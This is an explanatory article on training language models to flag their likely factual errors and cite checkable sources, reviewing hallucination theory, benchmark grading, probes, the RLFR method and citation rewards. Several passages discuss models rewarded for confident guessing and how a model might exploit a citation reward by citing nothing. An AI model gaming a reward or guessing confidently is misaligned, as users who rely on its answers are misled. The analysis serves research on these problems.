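# Training language models to flag their own factual errors and cite evidence

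## What it means for a model to flag its own likely error

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each by probabilities it learned from a large body of text. People use these models to answer questions, draft reports and summarise documents, but some of the output is false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the usual definition of a hallucination, an untrue answer that a model produces with confidence. Because a false sentence reads as confidently as the true ones around it, a reader who wants to be safe has to check them all.

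Training a model to flag its own errors is meant to make its answers quicker to check. The model writes its answer, names the statement most likely to be wrong, and cites evidence for what it has written. If the model usually flags the statement that is wrong, a person can check that one statement instead of all of them.

### A biography with ten claims

Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of a minor mathematician, and the model writes ten *claims*, statements that a person could each check as true or false on their own. Claim A names a little-known co-author. It has a 50% chance of being false and is hard to check, since the joint paper may survive only in a few libraries. Claim B gives a birth year. It has a 30% chance of being false, and a person can check it in a minute with a reference work. The other eight claims (nationality, university, field and so on) each have a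 2% chance of being false. These figures are invented, but it is fairly realistic for a few claims to carry most of the risk.

The expected number of false claims is the sum of each claim's chance of being false, 0.5 + 0.3 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.96, or about one error per biography. If the ten claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.98⁸, roughly 30%.

A *flag* is a mark a model puts on a claim in its own answer that it rates as likely to be wrong. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, with 0.96 expected errors in total. A single flag is most useful on claim A, which has a 0.50 chance of being false. Also flagging claim B, which has a 0.30 chance, covers 0.80 of the 0.96 expected errors, or 83%. The other eight claims account for only 0.16 expected errors, and someone who checks all eight will find nothing wrong 85% of the time. Flags can save checking time here only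 because the expected errors are concentrated in two claims. If each of the ten claims had a 9.6% chance of being false, the expected number of errors would be the same, but flagging a claim would be no more useful than picking one at random.

A flag on a true claim is a *false alarm*, and a false claim without a flag is a *miss*. Even a model that estimates each claim's chance of error exactly will produce both. If it flags only claim A, it raises a false alarm in 50% of such biographies and misses a wrong birth year in 30%. One false alarm is therefore poor evidence that a model flags badly, and judging its flagging requires looking at many flags together.

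*Calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, is also measured over many claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, claims to which a model gives a 30% chance of being false should turn out false about 30% of the time. But a model can be calibrated without identifying which claims are likely to be wrong. It could give every claim in the biography a 9.6% chance of being false and be calibrated over many such biographies. To flag errors usefully, it must also rank the claims by how likely they are to be false.

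A flag marks a claim as a likely error. A *critique* explains in writing what is wrong with an answer, and can come from the model that wrote the answer or from a critic, another model trained to find errors. A *citation* points from a claim to a source. The source *supports* the claim if it states or implies it, and a real source may do neither. HalluHard, a test that researchers in Switzerland and Germany published in early 2026, scores faulty references and unsupported content separately. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the best system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which still hallucinated in about 30% of cases. On research questions, search cut its rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. The rate at which the cited source failed to support the content fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%. A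 citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, and training a model to cite means rewarding it for citing sources that support its claims as well as exist.

### How reward changes a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts text well. In post-training, developers train the model to behave usefully, and one of their main tools is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each answer a numerical reward. The grader may be a person, another model or a simple comparison with a known solution. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. This process repeats over many thousands of rounds. Because the reward is only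 a number, with no explanation, training strengthens a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer if both receive the same reward.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models earned a separate reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and caution.

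### Why models leave their errors unmarked

Pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of arbitrary facts a pretrained model gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect the model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Facts that appear rarely, such as a little-known co-author or a birth year, are therefore good candidates for a flag.

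The proof compares writing with the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. For a calibrated model, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in classifying. Judging is therefore easier than writing in this setting, but the theorem doesn't cover the judging that flagging requires. The classifier in the proof is tested on a mixture of true statements and errors drawn uniformly at random, whereas a flagging model has to detect its own errors, which are harder to spot because the model gave them enough probability to write them.

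Still, a model can have some information about how likely its answers are to be correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart of results on multiple-choice questions for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were correct. They contrast such models with post-trained ones, which may become less calibrated. This leaves open why a model that has this information doesn't report it.

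*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that tests reward guessing. Suppose a question scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess scores p on average, so guessing is better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher average score. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, made the same point about school tests in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*: "Leaving it blank guarantees a zero." Flagging a likely error earns no credit under this grading either, because a grader that looks only at whether the answer is right gives the same mark with or without the flag.

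Such grading is common. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks (standard tests developers use to compare models) that were influential in 2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, shows the effect in two OpenAI models' scores on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on plain accuracy.

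The remedy proposed in the 2025 preprint is to subtract marks for wrong answers, as some school examinations have done for decades. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with chance p of being right then earns p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75, an error that is easy to check against its formula once someone points it out. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust how readily it answers. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up load limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up acronym.

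The 2026 paper tried this on four leading models of the time. As a simple defence against hallucination, each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this defence lowered every model's accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer concerned with rankings has reason to leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the defence raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models. Stating the penalty had an effect even without the defence. xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.02 under an unstated penalty of 1 and 0.22 when the question stated it. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the defence, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

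That experiment changed prompts and scoring without retraining a model, so the claim that better tests will lead to better-behaved models is an argument about what developers will do. Training evidence is more mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) recounts an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues to train on confidence targets stated in the prompt. They reported that the model failed to learn different behaviour for different targets, and the newer paper offers a method meant to fix this. In the same IBM article, IBM's Kate Soule raises the opposite danger, that a model that says "I don't know" every time is not very useful either.

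Grading may not fully explain why models rarely flag their own errors. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) suggests that post-training also contributes, because developers reward models for responding to material from users or search tools, but far less often for rejecting their own earlier reasoning. When told to check that reasoning, a model tends to redo the calculation and seldom identifies the faulty step. Models rebutted the same claim more readily when the experimenters relabelled it as outside material, though the most effective label varied with the model and the subject. The causal explanation is the paper's interpretation of these results. If it is correct, removing the reward for guessing would not be enough, and models would also need practice at identifying and marking sentences of their own.

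Answering "I don't know" is too coarse for a text with many claims. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they grant that counting degrees of error would be natural for a biography. Under their strict rule, with a penalty of 1 for an error, the ten-claim biography has a 30% chance of being wholly right and scores 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average. Writing nothing would score better, but the reader would lose eight claims that are almost certainly true. Leaving out only claims A and B raises the average to 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.70, but the reader still loses a birth year that has a 70% chance of being right. A flag lets the model keep such a claim and mark it as doubtful. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends calibration training from whole responses to single claims so that a model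 can flag the uncertain ones.

### The idea in 2018

The idea of training one system both to answer questions and to find flaws in answers predates modern chatbots. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard for a person to perform but easy to judge. In the hardest cases, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so the paper imagines a system that learns both to give answers and to point out flaws in them. It writes the simplest case as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that question q has an answer x that the human judge H still accepts whatever objection y is raised.

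Irving and colleagues give the example of asking a system where to go on holiday. The system proposes Bali, and the judge is inclined to agree. Then the judge hears an objection they had not considered, that the passport will not arrive in time. But that objection is flawed, because an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Since objections can also be wrong, they moved from a single system to a debate, a training game in which two models argue and a human picks the winner. The game rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they presented as something to test in each setting.

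Researchers have pursued the debate version ever since. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, still relies on a second powerful system to point out flaws in the first one's output. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results on whether debate helps the judge. A model that flags its own answer is closer to the single system of the 2018 introduction. It has no opponent that gains from showing the answer is wrong, so the reward for flagging has to make the model point out its own errors.

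## How a model finds the doubtful claim in its own text

Before a model can flag a claim, some procedure has to split the answer into claims, score each one for doubt and pick the one with the highest score. A developer can instead set a threshold and flag every claim that scores above it, so that the number of flags depends on how many claims are doubtful, and a sound answer gets none. Scoring the claims is much harder than picking among them, and splitting the answer badly can make the scores unreliable.

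### Splitting the answer into claims

The usual method comes from *FActScore* (2023), in which Min and colleagues measure how much of a long text is true. A sentence can be partly true, so they split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Suppose the mathematician's biography includes the sentence "Born in Leeds in 1902, she taught at Durham." It makes three claims: she was born in Leeds, she was born in 1902, and she taught at Durham. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) lays out the procedure, one step extracts the atomic facts and another checks each against a reference source. The score for a text y is

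f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. The ten-claim biography, with 0.96 expected errors, would score 0.904 on average. The score ignores what a text leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less. It also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong drug dose costs no more than a wrong middle name.

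Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. *MedScore* (2025) lists the failures that occur when medical answers written for patients are split. Some extracted claims make no sense without the surrounding sentences, some repeat one another, some drop a condition, and some are not in the original answer at all. For example, if an answer says that adults with healthy kidneys can take a drug, but the extracted claim is that adults can take it, the verifying model checks a claim the answer never made. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a statement with several parts is left whole, the verifying model tends to accept all of it on evidence for one part.

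Restoring missing context helps, but it has limits. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that missing context matters only when adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. Its example is a remark John made in a podcast episode about electric vehicles, which means something else outside that context. In *TriQua*'s (2026) comparison of methods for splitting text into claims, VeriScore's claims were the most self-contained but followed from the original text less often.

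Rewriting a claim makes it harder to flag, because the reader needs the mark on the original words of the answer and the rewritten claim no longer matches them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore skip the rewriting and mark entities, such as names, dates and citations, directly in the answer.

### Token probabilities and repeated samples

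The doubt score that takes the least computation reuses the probabilities by which a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) in a claim. The score is either perplexity, which measures how unlikely the chosen words were, or entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives. If the model wrote "1902" with a probability of 35% and had "1905" at 30%, both measures will be high at that point.

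Token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model can split probability between "born in" and "a native of" while assigning nearly all of it to one town. Once it has written the first half of an invented surname, it may complete the rest with a probability close to 1, which makes the whole name look reliable.

Semantic entropy, a measure from 2023, deals with the wording problem by comparing meanings. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how spread out the answers are across the groups: H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten samples give 1902, H is 0. If seven give 1902 and three give 1905, H is 0.61. The extra samples take time and money, and long answers are harder to compare, since another sample may not mention the birth year. Agreement also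 shows only that the model is consistent, since it can give the same wrong year ten times.

### Questioning the model

Cross-examination checks whether a claim contradicts the model's other answers. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023), a second model asks follow-up questions to the model that made the claim, then judges whether the answers are consistent with it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) uses a simple form of this method. A model that names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City may give a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is false, but not which one, and the method misses false beliefs that the model holds consistently.

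The developer can also ask the model how sure it is, either as a percentage or as a yes or no. A developer can train the percentage directly, by rewarding stated confidence that matches results. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use the yes-or-no form but read the answer from the model's probabilities. After the model has answered a question, they ask it whether the answer is correct and compute

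confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from its next token. They judge the result in two ways. AUC (they write AUROC) is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the small open model Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.26. It ranked its answers fairly well, but its confidence figures were far off. Further training on example answers, including examples of self-evaluation, improved the two figures to 0.91 and 0.05.

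Ranking claims by confidence is enough to pick the most doubtful one in an answer, but applying a threshold requires usable confidence values. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the untuned model looked up documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. The tuned model's share rose from 2% to 84%.

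They say in their abstract that reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable, but this overstates their results. Averaged over seven tasks, AUC was 0.81 before and after further reinforcement learning, while calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.135, which they attribute to the model's higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the comparison can't show the effect of that earlier training.

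### Probes

As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues use multiplies the activations h at one token by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability with the sigmoid function σ, so p = σ(w·h + b). An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002".

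To train the probe, they had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. The questions came from LongFact, an existing set, and LongFact++, a larger set they built with biographical, legal and citation questions. The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Recall is the share of false entities a method caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of the true ones.

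| Doubt score | Long answers: AUC | Long answers: recall | Trivia: AUC | Trivia: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 50% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with small trained additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes perform best on both kinds of text, but every method does worse on long answers, where flags would be most useful. Even the better probe would raise many false alarms on a mostly true text. If it caught 70% of the errors in the ten-claim biography at a 10% false-alarm rate, it would flag an average of 0.67 errors and 0.90 true claims, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

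Obeso and colleagues name two further weaknesses. Many errors connect real entities wrongly, for instance by crediting a real person with someone else's theorem, which leaves no false name or date to mark. The labels are also noisy. On passages with known errors, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors but wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. In a separate test on short questions, they stopped the model whenever the probe's score rose too high. Achieving a meaningful cut in hallucination this way also removed about half of the correct answers.

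### RLFR: a probe's reading as the reward

A probe can also supply the reward in training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire AI do this in *Features as Rewards*, using a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). "Features" are the concepts that a model's activations encode, such as whether a claim is true. The team applied RLFR to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model small enough to train at modest cost.

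To get labels, the team first had Gemma write 84,256 long answers to LongFact++ questions. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked each claim twice with web search. Technical failures during checking reduced the set to 76,849 answers, with about 65 checkable claims in each. Gemini found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, while the remaining 12% lacked enough information or got conflicting verdicts. The team then trained four probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and another estimates the chance that it is false. The other two grade Gemma's attempts to retract or correct a false claim, with one probe for each.

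In training, Gemma writes an answer and the first pair of probes scans it. When a claim's estimated chance of being false reaches 0.7, the system opens a separate context. It tells Gemma that a grader has flagged the claim in a student's text, and asks it to maintain, retract or correct the claim in a short continuation. The reply earns a reward as follows:

- An unreadable or badly formatted reply gets −0.2.
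- A reply that is vague, mentions the grading set-up or doesn't take the action it announced gets 0.
- A correction gets the correction probe's estimate of the chance that it fixed the error, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. If it is less specific than it should be, the maximum is 0.65.
- A retraction gets the retraction probe's estimate minus a penalty λ, kept within the same limits and multiplied by 0.65.

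A retraction is easier than a correction because Gemma only has to withdraw the claim, not replace it with a true one. Without a penalty, it could earn most of its reward by retracting. After each round, the system therefore changes the penalty λ by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4), which raises it whenever retractions exceed 40%. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.8 earns (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.65 ≈ 0.46, while a correction with the same rating earns 0.80.

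Gemma writes 32 replies to each flagged claim, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training can't raise its reward by changing its activations. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of rewards for the first 300 training steps at $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

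The team then tested the system on 999 new questions. For each flagged claim, it wrote 32 replies, chose the action that most of them took, inserted the highest-rated reply of that kind into the answer, and let Gemma continue writing. By the team's accounting, the number of false claims fell by 58%, from about 17.5 per answer to about 7.4. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims even with nothing inserted, 35 came from inserted replies reducing Gemma's errors in the text that followed, and only 13 came from the repairs themselves. Answers still contained about 59 claims with insertions, compared with 64 before, so the gain didn't come from saying much less.

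Much of the fall in errors also didn't require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma made about 31% fewer errors with the same probes and its own untrained replies inserted. Training improved the replies and the model's behavior, but the probes determined which claims were questioned. They missed 44% of the false claims. Of those they caught, the trained Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

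About 15% of the probes' flags were on true claims. Before training, Gemma kept roughly 30% to 45% of these claims, but after training it kept almost none. This is probably because the reward rules list positive rewards only for corrections and retractions, not for defending a claim. The 58% figure counts the true claims Gemma wrongly corrected or retracted as errors, and there was less than one per answer. But the trained Gemma no longer independently checks whether a flag is right. Gemini supplied both the training and test labels, so any mistake it makes regularly could go unnoticed in both, although the team checked samples by hand.

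### Knowing that, knowing where and saying so

A model may be able to detect that an answer is wrong without being able to locate the error, and it may be able to locate the error without reporting it. Xie and colleagues' yes-or-no question tests only whether the model can detect that something is wrong. For the ten-claim biography, which has a 70% chance of containing an error, a well-calibrated model should lean towards "no" every time, but that wouldn't tell the reader whether to check the co-author or the birth year.

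Even strong models had low detection rates on BIG-Bench Mistake, an early benchmark for locating errors by Tyen and colleagues (2024), as Song recounts in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Later results in mathematics are better. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) gave a judge model a solution divided into steps and asked which step, if any, contained the first error. The judge scored an F1 of 0.77 on ProcessBench, a test of this task, against 0.72 for a smaller model built to check steps. F1 on this test combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on those that don't. This is the developer's own result, and it measures a separate judge reading clearly marked steps, so it doesn't show that a model can find false facts in its own prose.

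In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) found that a model reviewing its work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it, had no significant advantage over a single review in the original session. The test used 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors inserted into each. The same model's reviews reached an F1 of 28.6% in a fresh session, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there. F1 combines precision, the share of findings that match an inserted error, with recall, the share of inserted errors found. The first version of the paper had claimed a clear advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that one set of records might not be genuine model output. The remaining records also lack the raw output, so the small differences deserve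 little weight.

All three scores were low, which is harder to dismiss. The fresh review and the single review in the original session each found under 30% of the errors, though about half of the factual ones. Song had inserted the errors, so Claude may never have treated them as true. A model probably has more trouble finding errors it produced itself.

LongFact++ and HalluEntity both test how well a method locates false words in factual prose. HalluEntity contains 157 biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in which annotators marked the false entities. The best long-answer results in the table above come from probes that read activations, which caught about 70% of false entities while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. A model asked to write down where its error is may do worse than a probe on its own activations. In the RLFR experiments, choosing the best of 256 replies by Gemma's own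 1-to-10 ratings gave a repair success rate nearly 15 percentage points lower than choosing by the probes.

Yang and Jia measured how often models admit an error they can recognize. They collected wrong answers that a model contradicted when questioned separately, so it had the knowledge needed to reject them. Then they let the model continue writing after each wrong answer. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters took back between 2% and 26% of these answers. The study left out reasoning models, which write out long deliberations and often take back what they have written.

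Yang and Jia considered two explanations. The models might detect the error as they write but not flag it, or they might treat the answer as true at that moment. A probe trained on other trivia questions supported the second explanation. It was poor at distinguishing the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but good at predicting which answers they would retract. Yang and Jia then shifted the activations at the end of an answer in the direction the probe associates with falsehood, and the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, including right ones. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction brought retractions close to zero.

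This seems to conflict with the success of Obeso and colleagues' probes, but those were trained on errors in models' own long answers. Yang and Jia's were trained on trivia questions whose wrong answers came from another model, and were tested only on errors that the model could refute when asked separately. Such a probe may pick up what the model treats as true as it writes, which can differ from what it says under separate questioning. This is a reason to search for doubtful claims after the answer is written, using separate questions, instead of waiting for the model to interrupt itself.

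Training can also make retraction more common. Yang and Jia fine-tuned the three models to add "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" after each reply, and the results were similar across models. Llama-3.1-8B went from rejecting 26% of its wrong answers to rejecting 85% on one set of questions, and from 15% to 90% on another. On the first set, the share of its rejections that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. The probe's readings also became more accurate, which suggests that the model had learned more than to add a phrase, though the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

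### False beliefs that raise no doubt

Suppose the model learned the mathematician's birth year from texts that all repeat the same misprint. It writes the wrong year with high probability, and ten new samples agree. It gives the same year every time under cross-examination and states 98% confidence in it. The birth year therefore looks safe on all four measures, and the model flags the claim about the co-author instead.

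A score computed from what happens inside the model can't separate a false belief from a true one if both look the same there. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch the false claim only by also flagging the true claims that resemble it. Calibration doesn't remove the problem, since a calibrated model still misses the few false claims among those it rates as safe. A probe trained on web-search labels may do a little better, since it could learn that some kinds of claim, such as legal citations, are often wrong even when the model is confident. It still couldn't tell which of two birth years came from a misprint if the model is confident of both.

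A second model helps only where it has learned something different from the first. In Song's follow-up experiment on the same 30 pieces, a fresh review by Claude plus one by another company's model found 57% of the inserted errors, compared with 43% for two fresh reviews by Claude. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that more accurate models made more similar errors. If both reviewers learned the same misprinted birth year, they need a source that neither of them wrote, such as a birth record, to find the error.

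## Training a model to cite evidence that can be checked

A birth record can correct a wrong birth year because no language model wrote the record. When a model cites such a record beside a claim, the reader can compare the two. To train a model to do this, a developer has to reward good citations, but a citation that is good in one respect can still be useless in another.

### Four questions about one citation

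Suppose the model cites a source for claim A in the mathematician's biography, that she wrote a paper with Harold Finch. A reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the model relied on the source when it wrote the claim.

A citation can fail on existence, support, truth or reliance. The model might cite an article about Finch, with a plausible title and volume number, in a journal that never printed one. It might cite a real obituary of the mathematician that never mentions Finch, so the source exists but doesn't support the claim. It might cite a local history whose author confused Harold Finch with his brother Henry and named Harold as her co-author. That source exists and supports the claim, but the claim is false. Or Harold may really be the co-author, and a library catalogue may confirm it, but the citation still fails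 on reliance because the model had the name from its training text and found the catalogue only afterwards.

A claim can also be true even though the model invented the source for it, so a reader who tries to check the claim won't find the source.

The four questions take very different amounts of work to answer. A program can look up a title in a database in seconds. A person or a model has to read the source to judge whether it supports the claim, and may need a second source to judge whether the claim is true. Readers can't tell from the finished text whether the model relied on the source, so a developer has to test for that by experimenting on the model.

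### GopherCite: quotes and human ratings

DeepMind's GopherCite was among the first models trained to give evidence with their answers. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). They had the model quote its source word for word because a rater can judge a short quote faster than a whole web page.

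GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and takes the top documents. It then writes answers from one document at a time, cycling through them until it has more answers than documents. Each answer contains a claim, the document's title and a quote from it. While the model writes the quote, the system can block every word that would depart from the document, so the model can't invent a quotation. A reward model, a separate model trained to predict human ratings, then scores the answers, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

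Because blocking ensures that the cited evidence exists, the training could focus on whether that evidence supports the answer. The team had no good collection of answers in this format to start with, so they showed Gopher a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and paid people to pick out the good ones. This gave them about 5,000 examples. They then repeated a cycle of four steps.

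1. Human raters compare two answers to the same question. They mark whether each is plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether its quote supports it. Then they choose the one they prefer.
2. The team fine-tunes Gopher on the answers that raters marked as both plausible and supported.
3. The team trains the reward model on the raters' choices. In the usual form of this method, the model gives each answer a score r and predicts that a rater will prefer the first of two answers with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), so a lead of one point means 73%. GopherCite's reward model also learned to predict the "plausible" and "supported" marks.
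4. In reinforcement learning, Gopher writes new answers and the reward model's scores serve as the reward. The improved model then supplies the answers for the next round of ratings.

The team ran the cycle four times for short factual questions and twice more for questions that need a longer explanation. To become raters, people had to agree with the researchers' preferences on 85% of a test set.

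Under their instructions, raters could mark an answer as supported only if the quote convinced them, without further information, that the whole answer was true. If they happened to know that the answer was false, they had to mark it as unsupported. The reward therefore reflected whether answers were true, but only as far as the raters knew, and few raters would know that a local history had confused Harold Finch with his brother.

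In the final test, raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of questions from a filtered part of Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. They did so for 67% of questions from ELI5 ("Explain like I'm five"), which ask for explanations. Menick and colleagues also let the system abstain when its best answer got a low score from the reward model. When it declined the lowest-scoring third of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

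Abstaining withholds good answers as well as bad ones. By those percentages, GopherCite would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it answered 100 factual questions. If it could abstain, it would answer 67, about 60 of them well and 7 badly, and so withhold 20 good answers and 13 bad ones. On the explanation questions, where it made more errors, it would withhold about 13 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it flagged these answers instead of withholding them, readers would still see the good ones.

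These percentages don't measure whether the answers are true. Menick and colleagues tested truthfulness separately with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, and found that GopherCite could support false claims with real quotes. The system treated any document the search returned as reliable, and it sometimes picked misleading passages even from reputable sources. They suggested that debate might one day provide a reward for quotes that don't mislead.

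### Rewarding references that exist

GopherCite could quote only text that its search had returned, but a model that writes references from memory can invent them. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, Goyal tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on real medical questions. The model invented 85.5% of its references.

Goyal trained the model with a program as the grader. The program searches for each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly publications, and accepts it if the title, authors, year and journal match a record closely enough. If an answer has v references that the program finds and f that it doesn't, the reward is

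R = (v − 2f) / (v + f) − 0.1u

where u is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references at all gets −1. With ten references, seven of them real, and a citation in every sentence, R is (7 − 6)/10 = 0.1. An answer therefore needs more than two thirds of its references to be real before it earns anything above zero.

After 750 training steps, the share of invented references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the average reward had risen from −1.56 to −1.31. The model gave 287 real references on the test questions, up from 168, and the share of answers in which it invented every reference fell from 39% to 28%. With more training, the share of invented references rose slightly, to 79.7% at the end. The test had only 40 questions, each answered four times.

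Goyal looked for signs that the model had exploited the reward, for example by repeating the same safe references or by citing less, and found none. The number of references per answer stayed between seven and eight. But the model could still have exploited the formula by citing nothing. If a share p of the references is real and every sentence has a citation, the average reward is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is higher than the −1 for citing nothing only when p is above one third. The share of real references never rose above 23%, so the model would have earned more at every stage by leaving out all its references, although Goyal had set the −1 to prevent that. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that a model already produces, and this one probably wrote too few answers without references for training to reinforce them. That might change with a longer run or a model that omits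 references more readily.

The training also changed which references the model chose. It named the *New England Journal of Medicine* 89 times, up from 68, and on a cancer question it cited the actual landmark trials. On a niche question, it cited famous papers on other subjects instead. The share of references with a DOI, a permanent code that links to a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. The grading program checks only whether a reference exists, so for claim A it would give full credit to a well-known history of mathematics that never mentions Finch.

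Citing an obscure source is also risky under this reward, because the program may reject a real reference, and the model then loses two points instead of gaining one. In a check on 47 references, the program accepted no invented ones but rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. The sample is too small to show that the program will never accept an invented reference.

### Rewarding support

To reward a model for citing sources that support its claims, the grader has to compare each claim with the text of its source. EvidenceRL, a 2026 method, applies such a reward to individual sentences. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the model to find faults in its own citations, which is close to flagging its own factual errors.

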